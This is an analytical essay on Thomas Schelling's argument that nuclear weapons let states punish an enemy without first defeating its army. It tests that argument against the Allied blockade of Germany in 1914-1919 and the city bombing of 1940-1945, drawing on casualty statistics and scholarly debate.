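# Hurting without first winning: nuclear weapons, military victory and the power to punish

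## Schelling's argument: why victory used to come first

In the study of war, coercion means using threatened or continuing harm to change an opponent's decisions. Rulers and besiegers practised it long before anyone wrote a theory of it. Tami Davis Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, suggests that sustained social science work on coercion began with Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling, an American economist, wrote it when arguments about nuclear weapons dominated strategy.

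The book's first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argues that in the hundred years or so before 1945, a state fighting a roughly equal power usually had to beat its enemy's army before it could do decisive harm to the enemy's people. Nuclear weapons, with the aircraft and missiles that carry them, removed that condition. A government could now devastate a country whose army was intact, even while its own army was losing.

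Schelling qualified this claim more than a short summary suggests, and some of the qualifications are important. The claim also depends on a distinction between two uses of force.

### Taking and hurting

A state can take some of what it wants by force. It can occupy a province, sink a fleet or expel an invader, whatever its opponent wants, as long as the opponent is too weak to stop it. Schelling called this brute force and pointed out that it also works on weeds and floods. The power to hurt is the ability to cause pain or loss that a victim would give something up to avoid, so it works only on someone with something to lose. Burning a village captures nothing, and its only possible use, other than revenge, is to make people in the next village give in to save their own.

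Schelling's most everyday example is an arrest. An officer can stun or disable a man by brute force, but the man then can't walk to jail. If the officer instead uses a hold that hurts when the man resists and eases when he moves along, the man will walk there himself.

Brute force and the power to hurt also add up differently when both sides have them. When armies fight over a city, each offsets the other's strength, and only one can end up with the city. But each side can burn the other's cities, and doing so doesn't reduce the damage to its own. Brute force achieves something only when it is used, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid harm that has not happened yet. In 1847 the American army took Mexico City and then traded it back for what Washington wanted from the war, without anyone having to spell out what the army could have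 done to the capital.

That sort of bargain needs certain things in place. The victim has to know what the coercer wants, and has to believe that the harm will stop, or never start, if it complies. A prisoner who expects to die whatever he says has no reason to talk. And the decision stays with the victim throughout, which is why, in Biddle's view, coercion is difficult even for very powerful states. She cites the scholar Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and put the success rate of compellence at only about 35 per cent. (Compellence is Schelling's word for coercion that aims to make a target act, where deterrence aims to make it hold still.)

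The same violence can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling's example was Verdun, where German forces wore down the French army in 1916. The battle was brute force if the purpose was to remove French infantry from the war, but coercion if it was to make the loss of so many sons and fathers unbearable to France.

Another pair of terms, punishment and denial, distinguishes threats by what they put at risk. The political scientist Glenn Snyder did much to develop the theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Punishment is harm to what an opponent values, such as its people or economy. Denial means stopping an opponent from achieving its aim by force, or convincing it that it cannot. A country that fears invasion can threaten to wreck the invader's cities, or it can station enough troops on the border to make an invasion look hopeless. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's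 Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes Snyder's caveat that no absolutely sharp line separates the two. Border troops, for example, do both, since they block an attack and also kill attackers.

The same weapons once served both to deter an attack and to fight it off. As Kirkus Reviews summarised Snyder's point, the long-range bomber and then the nuclear weapon changed this. In Schelling's extreme case, killing a hundred million Soviet citizens would be a terrible punishment for an attack on the United States but would do nothing to stop it.

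Yamashita also reproduces a formula, which he credits to Alexander George, for the calculation that a would-be attacker makes. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage it expects to suffer and B is what it would gain. Rearranged, the condition is p > B / (B + C + R). If cost and damage together are 99 times the gain, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent should deter; if they equal the gain, the chance has to exceed one half. Yamashita places punishment at the end where damage is high and retaliation is doubtful, and denial at the other end. He offers the formula only as a model of sorts. It probably fits denial better than punishment, since it counts the gain only when no retaliation comes, and an attacker who suffers punishment may still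 keep the land.

### The army in the way

Until 1945, a state could usually hurt an equally strong enemy only after defeating its forces. Schelling retells a story from the Greek soldier and writer Xenophon, who once served under a foreign commander against local tribes. In this telling, the commander's troops first had to scatter the enemy's fighters and occupy their land. Then he burned the villages and sent prisoners into the hills to warn the people there that he would burn their other villages and their crops too unless they came down and submitted. He had no particular use for the land. Military victory, which Schelling calls "the price of admission", put him in a position to threaten people.

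States had to win first, Schelling argues, because of geography and technology. Armies on land move in two dimensions. They form up facing each other, and each one covers its own country while it tries to push into the other's. If an attacker breaks a little way through the line, it reaches a few villages and cannot do much to the nation. A deep breakthrough lets it do far more harm, but also tears the defending army apart and usually ends the military phase of the war. So a state could hardly ever do decisive harm to people whose army was still in the field. In Schelling's account, the German army did not bayonet French civilians by the million in the First World War because the Allied line was in the way, not because the Germans showed restraint.

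Because an army had to win before it could punish the enemy's people, the worst suffering fell on the losing side. Ancient victors often killed the men of a defeated territory and sold the women and children, and the losers could not do the same to them. A leader who felt sure of winning could therefore feel fairly sure that his own people would be safe, and Schelling observed that this confidence once made some leaders enthusiastic about war.

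The need to win first also left much of the coercion until after the fighting. In surrender talks, the winner offers to withhold the harm it could now do in exchange for what it wants. France became vulnerable to that kind of threat in 1940, once its army had collapsed. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards. Schelling counted this as a successful use of violence, because the threat worked and Germany did not need to carry it out.

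Before 1945, a country could use naval blockade or aerial bombing to hurt an enemy without first defeating its army. Schelling judged that in Europe neither was quite enough by itself in either world war, at least within a tolerable time. His clearest example is the V-2, the rocket that Germany fired at Britain late in the Second World War. It flew over the Allied armies, but it carried only conventional explosive, and too little of that to make the British give anything up.

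### Where the rule never held

Schelling limited the rule to wars between roughly equal powers, and to about the century that ended with the Second World War. He had many counterexamples outside those limits, most of them involving a strong power and a weak one.

When Caesar was subduing Gaul, he sometimes had to fight through armed men before he could make an example of a tribe, and sometimes met almost no resistance. He preferred to keep several hundred hostages from the tribes he distrusted, so that he didn't have to send an expedition to punish them. Colonial powers sent punitive expeditions that burned villages after the inhabitants had escaped into the bush. In 1868 General Sheridan went after the Cheyenne in their winter camps because they could not move their animals or villages in that season. Britain used aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s to force Arabian tribes into submission. Schelling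 admired a lecture on the method by Lord Portal, a British air marshal, who insisted that a tribe must have an alternative to being bombed and must be told plainly what it is.

In some conflicts, the attackers already live among the people they want to hurt. Greeks and Turks on Cyprus could injure each other indefinitely, although neither side could take or hold what it wanted. Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British, but they caused enough pain and frustration to eventually influence the decision. In Algeria, the French army kept trying to turn the war into a contest of strength by destroying the nationalists or screening them off from their victims, but there was no front along which to separate them. The French finally resorted to inflicting pain themselves, and that failed.

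In all these places, defenders could not protect the people under attack. A weak tribe's warriors could not cover its villages, and no army could stand between an Algerian bomber and the street he lived on. This suggests a slightly different reading of the old rule, that attackers needed victory only when something stood between them and their victims, as it usually did. On this reading, nuclear weapons exposed the strongest states to what weak peoples had faced for centuries, being hurt without first being defeated.

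The victims' pain also has to matter to whoever makes the decisions. Schelling noted that between 1648 and Napoleon, monarchs in much of western Europe fought over territory with mostly mercenary armies. The king of Prussia and the emperor of Austria cared little about a Bohemian farmer's loyalty, and wrecking the farm only made the territory less valuable. Once whole nations were fighting and their people had some say in whether to continue, hurting the people could serve a purpose.

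### What nuclear weapons changed

Like the V-2, a nuclear-armed bomber or missile can pass over the enemy's army, but its payload can destroy a city. This makes possible what Schelling called "monstrous violence to the enemy without first achieving victory". In *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, James Wirtz (2018) points out the odd consequence that a country's forces could be fully ready for combat while the country behind them lay in ruins.

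At that point, winning a war no longer keeps a country safe, because the losing side can destroy the winner's cities before or after its defeat. The losing side may even have more reason than the winner to threaten cities. Schelling remarked that General Sherman's march through Georgia, the Union army's campaign to make the American Civil War unbearable for Southerners, might have made more sense if the North had been losing.

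The world wars were limited by surrender, since the loser gave up before the winner had used all the violence available to it. If most of the destruction can happen in the first hours, no surrender will come in time to prevent it, so governments have to show restraint while they are still fighting. Schelling used the Korean War as evidence that they could. Both sides fought furiously on the peninsula, but neither used nuclear weapons, and the fighting stayed out of Chinese and Japanese territory.

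Schelling applied the same reasoning to a June 1962 speech by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary. McNamara proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should attack the enemy's forces and leave its cities alone, to give the enemy the strongest possible incentive to spare American cities. He said this was much like how commanders had approached earlier wars. Schelling called it a sensible way to think about war but rejected the comparison. He argued that earlier commanders attacked the enemy's army because they could not do anything decisive to the nation behind it, whereas a commander who can destroy the cities but holds back is using them as hostages.

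Nuclear weapons also threatened to reverse the old sequence. If a state cannot disable the enemy's forces without destroying the enemy's country, it has nothing left to spare when it wins, and so nothing to bargain with.

### What Schelling did not claim

Schelling stressed that mass killing was possible before nuclear weapons. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he argued that the United States could probably have exterminated its population without them, through bombing, blockade, eventually invasion and, if necessary, the deliberate spread of disease. Against people who cannot defend themselves, an ice pick can do most of what a nuclear weapon does. But the killing would have been slow. The United States had no reason to do it, and Schelling doubted that anyone could have kept up the will to do it once the fury of the war had passed.

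Schelling thought speed was what made nuclear weapons different. A catastrophic war could fit into the time that a person can stay awake. Killing that once required a long campaign, with many people involved and many chances to stop, could follow from one central decision. He worried that there would be no pause for politics, and that computerised plans might take the war out of human control once it began. He doubted, though, that slowness was a reliable cure. The First World War could have ended at any time after the Battle of the Marne in 1914, and there was ample time for reflection, but it went on for four years. He also thought that nuclear war did not have to be fast. If the bombs could fall only one a day, he suggested, the war would look more like guerrilla terror on a massive scale.

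Schelling wrote that nuclear weapons might make the difference he described, but immediately added that they might not. Vulnerable weapons could undo the change. If a surprise attack can destroy an opponent's bombers and missiles before they leave the ground, the side that shoots first wins in the old sense and the loser cannot retaliate, just as only the slower of two gunfighters dies although each is able to kill the other. The change therefore depends on what strategists call a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could still do unacceptable damage.

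A state can have this power and still not get its way. Schelling gave examples in his preface to the 2008 edition. American nuclear weapons did not deter North Korea from invading the South, or China from joining that war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although they knew it had nuclear weapons. He thought they might have judged, perhaps correctly, that Israel had too much at stake in the taboo on nuclear use to break it.

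### Threats that the target can fight

The political scientist Richard Harknett later described a threat as contestable if the target can block or blunt its execution by fighting back, as a country shielded by its army can. In *Information Warfare and Deterrence* (1996), he applied the idea to the costs that a deterring state promises to inflict. He argued that opponents generally see the costs of conventional retaliation as contestable, whereas the effects of nuclear weapons are so dependable that their costs "seem incontestable".

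Wirtz based his comparison of nuclear and conventional deterrence on this idea. To carry out a conventional threat, a state has to fight its way through the target's forces, which will do everything they can to stop it. Only fighting shows whether it can, so the target can hope that the threat will fail. The French and British armies of early 1940 were a serious deterrent on paper, but they stopped deterring Hitler once he became convinced that a fast armoured attack would break them. Germany attacked, and France was out of the war in about six weeks.

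Nuclear threats are much harder to contest. By Wirtz's figures, a one-megaton air burst promptly kills half the people living within five miles, and after the detonation there is virtually nothing the victim can do to reduce the effect. Defences or a pre-emptive strike might cut the number of weapons that arrive, but one is enough to ruin a city. Wirtz calls nuclear threats "largely" uncontestable, and his claim is about attacks with more than a few weapons. An opponent able to destroy a small arsenal on the ground could contest the threat very effectively, which is the gunfighter problem again.

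A threat can also be uncontestable without being credible, since a target may be certain that the weapons would work and still doubt that anyone would use them over a minor dispute. Conventional threats are doubted mainly because the army may be unable to carry them out, whereas nuclear threats are doubted because the weapon is out of proportion to the dispute. Wirtz adds that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to a campaign of gradually mounting pain. They are hard to use in small doses, and a victim of the first few might see little point in giving in, having concluded that nothing much worse could follow. Conventional bombing can be done in small doses, but Biddle reports the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that leaders who care enough about the stakes will often let their populations bear the pain, and that air power coerces best through denial.

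Harknett's article was about attacks on information networks, where he expected contestability to be high. A network with spare routes can lose a segment and keep working, so a threat to cut one may not frighten anyone. He also thought that attacks on a society's energy, transport or financial networks would be hard to deter, since the victim might never find out who was responsible. Anne-Marie Slaughter, introducing the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, saw similar limits to the book. She noted that arms now include computer viruses and that governments struggle to make a threat heard among thousands of individuals and organisations.

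### Five conditions

In his examples, Schelling returns to the same points whenever he considers whether a state can hurt an enemy without first defeating it. This report groups them under five headings of its own. The points concern a state's ability to do harm and to bargain with it, though a victim may still refuse the bargain.

- Reach: the means of harm can get past the defender, as bayonets could not while an army stood in the way.
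- Scale: the damage is large enough for the victim to give something up to avoid it, which the V-2's payload was not.
- Speed: the harm comes soon enough to matter, a test that conventional bombing failed in Europe by Schelling's reckoning.
- Survival: the means of harm outlast a counterattack, so that shooting first does not settle the matter.
- Control: whoever commands the harm can withhold or stop it if the victim complies, because a victim who will suffer in any case has no reason to give way.

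## The blockade of Germany, 1914-1919

From August 1914 to July 1919, Britain, France and later the United States used their navies to cut Germany off from most of its overseas trade. Food ran short in German cities from 1915, and hungry civilians died in large numbers while the German army was still undefeated in France and Belgium. This is the hardest case from before air power to reconcile with Schelling's rule that victory had to come before decisive harm. Whether it refutes him depends on how much of the hunger the blockade caused and whether the hunger changed any decision in Berlin.

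### Closing the sea

Navies had traditionally blockaded an enemy by stationing warships outside its ports. By 1913 torpedoes, mines, submarines and coastal guns had made that too dangerous, so the British Admiralty chose a "distant blockade". *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer, 2020) describes a barrier from the English Channel to Norway. Patrols stopped merchant ships and sent suspicious ones into ports such as Kirkwall in Orkney. Customs officers there examined the cargo, and a committee in London decided whether to release it, unload part of it or send the ship to a prize court. Germany's merchant fleet of about 1,500 ships had left the oceans within a week of the outbreak of war. The Allies captured 245 of them, and most of the others stayed in neutral ports until the war ended.

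At first the Allies limited what they would seize. They could always take arms and explosives, which were "absolute contraband", but they could take food and fuel, which were "conditional contraband", only if it was meant for the armed forces. In the autumn of 1914 the British government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a military area and began sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain and France responded in March by banning all goods going to or coming from Germany.

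Germany could still get supplies through neutral countries. In a year, exports from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. Dutch farmers sold their produce to Germany, and the Netherlands replaced it with food from overseas, a trade that searches at sea could not detect. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted at a secret meeting that Germany would have lost the war in early 1916 without supplies from the neutrals.

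The Allies had to pressure neutral countries to hurt Germany. They negotiated agreements that held neutral imports of essential goods to pre-war quantities, and by the autumn of 1916 Britain had persuaded the Dutch to limit their exports to Germany. Because an offended neutral might join the other side, the Foreign Office ran the policy, over the objections of admirals who wanted it harsher. After the United States entered the war in 1917, it placed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands, and Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing. By 1918, German imports had fallen to a fifth of their pre-war volume.

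### Germany's answer

Germany replaced some of what it had lost. Its chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and by the end of 1915 German industry was producing 90 per cent of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70 per cent of what farms needed. The army also stripped occupied Belgium and northern France of coal, machinery and metal.

Germany's other response was to blockade Britain with submarines, which could slip past a surface fleet that Germany had no hope of beating. In December 1916 the head of the German Admiralty staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to sue for peace after five months. At first the plan worked. Sinkings averaged almost 630,000 tons a month in the first four months, and the British First Sea Lord warned of certain disaster. Britain then grouped its merchant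 ships into convoys escorted by warships, and 99.1 per cent of the 16,693 ships in these convoys arrived safely. It also rationed food and ploughed up more land. Britain thus successfully countered a threat that was contestable in Harknett's sense.

### Counting the dead

In December 1918 the German health office attributed 762,796 civilian deaths to the blockade, a figure usually rounded to 763,000. The office counted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and blamed all of them on the blockade. It had a motive to do so with peace talks approaching. Howard, in *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany*, notes that a critic in 1944 called the figure part of a "hateful legend" meant to counter Allied claims for reparations. In 1928 the office's own former president published a lower figure of 424,000, which included deaths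 from a lack of heating. Kramer reports that estimates in later histories range from 478,500 to 800,000.

Howard made a new count from German statistics. He took the 945,835 civilian deaths in 1913 within Germany's post-war borders as the normal level and subtracted that number from the total for each later year.

| Year | Civilian deaths above the 1913 level |
|---|---|
| 1914 | 42,369 |
| 1915 | 8,871 |
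| 1916 | 11,751 |
| 1917 | 68,598 |
| 1918 | 271,047 |
| 1919 | 71,449 |
| Total | 474,085 |

By Howard's monthly figures, about 219,000 of these deaths occurred in October and November 1918, when the influenza pandemic was at its worst. That is nearly half the total for all six years. Howard still attributes most of the deaths to hunger. He relies on the 1928 study, which attributed only about 10,000 of the extra deaths in 1918 to influenza, a figure that is hard to believe given the timing. He also cites estimates of 150,000 and 209,000 German influenza deaths, and the higher one would leave only about 62,000 of that year's excess deaths to explain.

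Deaths from hunger can't be fully separated from deaths from influenza. American investigators concluded in January 1919 that starvation itself rarely killed people, but that infections killed those it had weakened. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling counted Germans who died of influenza as victims of the blockade. That probably goes too far, since the same influenza killed many people in countries with plenty to eat.

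The comparison with 1913 also misses some deaths. Births in Germany fell by half during the war, from 1.84 million a year to 0.93 million. About 15 in every 100 babies died in their first year, so the fall in births alone would have reduced deaths in 1918 by roughly 130,000. Millions of men were also in the army and so not in the civilian count. The number of extra deaths may well be higher than Howard's figure, but we can't tell from any of these totals how many the blockade caused.

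Measurements of children avoid some of these problems. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, used records of German schoolchildren's heights and weights that had gone unanalysed for nearly a century. Doctors and teachers made about 590,000 measurements between 1914 and 1924, with a gap in 1915. Cox compared each year with 1914, adjusting for age, sex, region and social class. Average height was lowest in 1918, at 1.8 centimetres below the 1914 level. Weight responds faster than height to changes in diet, but it was lowest a year later, in 1919, at 0.57 kilograms below the 1914 level. Working-class children lost the most, while richer families seem to have bought food on the black market.

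This is strong evidence against the old charge that German hunger was mostly propaganda. It is weaker evidence about what caused the hunger, because children would have been just as hungry whether the blockade stopped the grain or German farmers kept it back.

### The blockade and the German farm

Before the war, Germany imported about a fifth of its food by calories and over two fifths of its fats. Cox puts the imported share of food at a quarter, and some historians put it at a third or more. Even on the higher estimates, Germany grew most of its own food, and much of the wartime shortage came from problems with this domestic supply.

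The army took two thirds of the men who worked on farms, and many of the horses. In Westphalia, for which Kramer has figures, the area planted with wheat and potatoes shrank by almost a third. The government set maximum prices for food, so farmers held back their produce and sold it illegally. In the "turnip winter" of 1916-17, when people in the cities lived on swedes, farmers in districts with a surplus hoarded potatoes or fed them to their animals. The shortage was very unequal. According to figures that Howard reproduces, ordinary consumers ate 145 grams of meat a day in 1914 and 28 grams in 1918, while people who produced their own food went from 60 grams to 90.

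Kramer also objects to blaming the navy for every lost import. Russia had supplied a fifth of Germany's imported wheat and almost half its imported bran, and the British Empire had supplied almost half its oilseeds. Both were at war with Germany and would have stopped selling to it even without a naval blockade. He concludes that the blockade and the wider economic war together caused at most half of the food shortage that was due to external causes, and that causes inside Germany probably mattered more. Russian cities were also hungry by 1916, although Russia had been a large exporter of food before the war.

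Control of the sea did make a real difference to Germany's wheat supply. The United States had supplied about a million of the 2.5 million tons that Germany imported in 1913, and it stayed neutral until 1917, so it could otherwise have kept selling. An embargo by hostile suppliers can also hurt people behind an undefeated army. But many of the domestic causes of the hunger came from keeping that army in the field, which took men and horses and had first claim on food. Without a land war that absorbed so much of the German economy, the blockade could not have produced the same hunger.

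### The collapse of 1918

A blockade could defeat Germany by punishment, if hungry people forced their government to stop fighting, or by denial, if the army ran out of supplies. Schelling observed that it was never quite clear which of these a blockade was meant to do. People argued for both, and nobody had to choose as long as both seemed legitimate.

Historians are similarly divided. According to Howard, the first British official histories contradicted each other. A. C. Bell argued that the blockade had fomented revolution and brought down the Kaiser's government. Sir James Edmonds thought that the food shortages began only after the armistice and that the revolution had caused them. Howard's evidence of hunger in German cities in October 1918 counts heavily against Edmonds. An essay in the Dublin Review of Books is closer to Bell, describing the blockade as an attempt to break German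 morale that succeeded after a slow start. Osborne (2014), in *Naval Warfare*, makes the milder claim that it contributed to Germany's defeat. Niall Ferguson, whom Cox quotes, considered the idea that Germany was starved into defeat "almost certainly wrong".

Kramer agrees with Ferguson about hunger. He argues that the Allies won on the battlefield and that civilian morale played no part in the German high command's decision to end the war. The blockade was almost complete by 1918, yet Germans had more to eat than in 1917, though less fat and protein. Kramer quotes Albrecht Philipp, a member of the German parliament, who said in 1927 that the food situation had not been bad enough to justify giving up. Philipp's statement is weak evidence, because he belonged to a nationalist party with its own reasons for insisting that Germany could have fought on. The order of events is better evidence,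 since General Ludendorff already feared by the end of September 1918 that the army was falling apart, and the revolution came only in November.

The case that the blockade worked by denial is better. Germany had imported 90 per cent of its oil, most of it from the United States. In mid-October Crown Prince Rupprecht, who commanded an army group, reported that his lorries lacked fuel. He expected the air force to be grounded within two months if Romanian petrol stopped coming. Kramer thinks shortages of oil and raw materials mattered more militarily than shortages of food, though he attributes them mostly to Germany's enemies owning the resources. If he is right, the blockade mainly helped the Allies to win the military contest that Schelling thought they had to win.

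The people who went hungry also had little say in whether the war continued. The army fed its combat troops first, and farmers and the rich could get their own food, which left about two thirds of civilians short. The high command could keep fighting as long as its soldiers were willing.

### After the armistice

The fighting stopped on 11 November 1918, but the Allies kept the blockade in place. Kramer says they wanted to make sure that Germany could not resume the war. Howard adds that they also wanted to suppress revolution in Central Europe, and describes the blockade as changing from an instrument of war into one of diplomacy. In March 1919, after the German government warned of a Bolshevik uprising, the Allies relaxed the blockade enough to let in relief supplies. Germany imported about 346,000 tons of grain, flour and fodder by 28 June, when it signed the Treaty of Versailles. The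 Allies lifted the blockade on 12 July.

This fits Schelling's sequence of victory first and coercion second, though imperfectly, because the Allies had been able to keep food out of Germany before they won. Victory meant that Germany could no longer fight back and could get relief by signing a specific document. Allied troops were also on the Rhine by then, so it is difficult to say how much of the pressure to sign came from hunger.

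How much harm the blockade did in those months is also disputed. Howard counts 245,299 extra civilian deaths between the armistice and the lifting of the blockade, but 40 per cent of them occurred in November 1918, at the height of the influenza epidemic. American soldiers entering the Rhineland found people in the countryside well fed, while other witnesses described starving children on the edge of Berlin. Both accounts could be true, since farmers were still hoarding food. Kramer notes that the German army was also holding one and a half million tons of food.

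### The five conditions

The Allies could blockade Germany because they controlled the sea. British battle cruisers destroyed Germany's main overseas squadron off the Falkland Islands in December 1914, and the German battle fleet never broke the barrier in the North Sea. The Allies only had to contain that fleet, not sink it. Winning in one domain can therefore let an attacker hurt people whom an undefeated army protects in another. The attacker still has to overcome the defenses along its route, and in this case the Allies also needed neutral countries along the way to cooperate.

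Germans suffered on a large scale during the blockade, although German policy was responsible for much of the hardship. This hardship did not make Germany give up before its army was failing.

The blockade's worst failing was its slowness. A British naval memorandum of 1905 had predicted that economic pressure would take time to work. The historian Nicholas Lambert argued in 2012 that Britain had planned a quick economic knockout, but Kramer finds little evidence for this. The war lasted more than four years. City bombing was the next attempt to hurt an enemy without first defeating its army, and its advocates hoped it would work faster.

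The blockade held up well. Winter storms and submarine raids battered the old cruisers that first patrolled the northern waters, so Britain replaced them with armed merchant ships and expanded the squadron from eight vessels to forty. Germany came closest to reversing the two sides' positions in the spring of 1917, when it attacked Britain's own supplies.

The Allies also had control, because they could let ships through whenever they chose, as they did in March 1919. During the fighting they used this power mostly to win the war, and only afterwards to obtain a particular concession. They had less control over how long the harm lasted. Even with foreign food aid, working-class children did not regain their pre-war weight until 1921.

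## City bombing in Europe, 1940-1945

Aircraft gave governments a more direct way than blockade to hurt an enemy whose army was still undefeated. Germany bombed British cities from 1940, and Britain and the United States bombed German cities on a much larger scale until 1945. The main American estimate is that the Allied raids killed about 300,000 civilians in Germany. German bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 in Britain. Before the war, many people had expected much lighter bombing to force a country to surrender within weeks. Britain never surrendered, and Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun it.

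### What people expected of the bomber

The Italian general Giulio Douhet made the best-known case for bombing cities in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that armies no longer protected the people behind them, because aircraft could fly over the front and attack cities with explosives, fire and gas. Civilians would then demand peace while their army was still in the field. Douhet thought an air force had to win command of the air first, but he expected it to do so quickly by destroying enemy aircraft on the ground, and he had little faith in fighters or anti-aircraft guns as a defence. *The Blitz Companion* lists his book among the milestones of the period, along with the British politician Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning that "the bomber will always get through".

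British officials tried to forecast what bombing would do to London. *Arithmetic of Stress*, by Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of Britain's wartime social policy, compares their forecasts with what happened. They thought Germany might drop 3,500 tons of bombs on the capital in the first 24 hours, and an average of 700 tons a day for at least the first fortnight. They expected each ton to kill or injure 50 to 72 people, a rate based mostly on a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918. One estimate for a sixty-day attack was 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured.

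If these forecasts had been right, Schelling's old rule would have ended in 1939 rather than 1945.

### The Blitz

The heaviest German attack, the Blitz, lasted from September 1940 to May 1941. *The Blitz* gives a death toll of 41,480. About 57,000 tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom in 1940 and 1941. The yearly totals in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* add up to 43,685 deaths for those two years, or less than one per ton. Many of the bombs landed in open country. Titmuss estimates that a ton dropped on a large city at night killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen. Officials had assumed that a third of all casualties would die, or roughly 17 to 24 people per ton, which was four or five times Titmuss's estimate.

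They had also expected a heavier attack, starting as soon as war broke out, but Germany had not built an air force for that. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey questioned nearly all of Germany's surviving leaders in 1945 and concluded in its summary report, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), that Hitler had wanted aircraft mainly to support short ground campaigns.

British fighters also reduced the casualties from bombers they didn't shoot down. The German air force failed to defeat them in daylight and switched mainly to night raids in September 1940. Government researchers found that a ton of bombs caused about 50 per cent more casualties by day, when people were out in the streets or packed into offices and factories. This explains little of the error in the forecasts, which already assumed night raids.

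By June 1941 the raids had made about 2.25 million people homeless, a harm that officials had underestimated and hardly planned for. But the predicted mass panic didn't happen, and Britain did not ask for terms.

### The battle for the air over Germany

The Royal Air Force (RAF) tried bombing German industry by day in 1940 and gave up because it lost too many aircraft. It then tried to hit oil and aircraft plants at night, but its crews could not find them often enough. So it turned to whole cities, which were easier to find. German defences therefore pushed the RAF towards bombing civilians, even though they could not keep its bombers out.

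On three nights in July and August 1943 the RAF destroyed about a third of the houses in Hamburg. German estimates at the time were 60,000 to 100,000 dead, though later counts are nearer 40,000. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might bring the war to a rapid end. The Hamburg raids were probably the closest that bombing came to doing what Douhet had promised. The RAF went on to wreck one city after another, but the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that no later raid had the same shock effect.

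The Americans attacked by day and aimed at particular industries. They believed that heavily armed bombers in close formation could defend themselves without fighter escorts. On 17 August 1943 they sent 200 bombers to Schweinfurt, which produced about half of Germany's ball bearings, and lost 36. On 14 October they sent 228 and lost 62, and another 138 came back damaged. They then suspended unescorted raids deep into Germany and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months, which gave Germany time to disperse the industry.

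The Americans went back in early 1944 with long-range fighters, above all the P-51 Mustang. At first the fighters had stayed close to the bombers to protect them. Now their pilots had orders to seek out and attack German fighters at every opportunity, and they claimed more than 1,100 a month from January to March. Bombing the aircraft factories achieved much less. German output rose from 15,596 aircraft in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944, but Germany was also losing experienced pilots, and later ran short of fuel to train new ones. By the spring its air force could no longer defend effectively. German generals said they had only 80 operational planes in France to oppose the Normandy landings in June.

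The Allies bombed Germany most heavily after defeating its air force. They dropped 150,700 tons of bombs in all of 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944 alone. They had to win in the air before they could bomb on this scale, but they could do it without first defeating the German army. Allied commanders planned to use bombing mainly to prepare the way for an invasion, though some airmen hoped it would win the war by itself.

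The Allies lost about 158,500 airmen in the whole air war in Europe, roughly one for every two German civilians killed. More than 40,000 Allied aircraft were lost or damaged beyond repair.

### Production and morale

The Survey's report *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) estimates that bombing killed 305,000 German civilians and wounded 780,000. The researchers based this on interviews with 3,711 Germans in the American, British and French zones of occupation. They left out soldiers, police, displaced people and concentration camp prisoners, so the full toll was probably higher. The Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) says that 1.36 million tons of bombs fell inside Germany. On these figures, it took about four and a half tons of bombs to kill one civilian.

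Until the autumn of 1944, the RAF's city raids did not substantially affect German war production. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, and output usually recovered within a few weeks. Many factories also ran only one shift, so managers could replace wrecked machines with idle ones. Armaments production tripled after Albert Speer took charge of it in early 1942. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that even the attacks on ball-bearing plants had a measurable effect on essential war production.

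Attacks on oil did far more. From May 1944 the bombers hit the plants that made fuel from coal, and hit them again whenever repair crews got them running. Output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. The largest plant, Leuna, was attacked 22 times with 18,328 tons of bombs, and averaged 9 per cent of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. In early 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians on the Vistula, but they had no fuel and the Russians overran them. Bombing oil was a form of denial, and it depended on armies to take advantage of it.

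Bombing lowered civilian morale. In interviews in June and July 1945, three quarters of Germans said that by the beginning of 1944 they had thought the war was lost, although the researchers judged that other military events had done more than bombing to convince them. People in bombed towns had been more willing to surrender than people elsewhere. Germans had good reason to tell the occupying powers that they had stopped believing in Hitler long ago, but this is less likely to explain the difference between bombed and unbombed towns, since people in both had the same reason.

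Morale was no lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns of the same size that had received far fewer bombs. The researchers suggested that the heaviest raids left people too apathetic to resist the regime's controls. They also noted that people with poor morale tended to leave after the early raids, so the comparison may understate how much heavy bombing lowered morale.

Unhappy Germans mostly kept working. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. The Survey concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. As in 1918, the people who suffered most had little say in whether the war continued.

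Pape bases his case for denial over punishment on the bombing campaigns he compared in *Bombing to Win* (1996), where he concluded that punishment with conventional weapons rarely coerces. Germany fits his argument well, since Hitler held out under the city raids and bombing hurt the German war effort most when it deprived the army of fuel.

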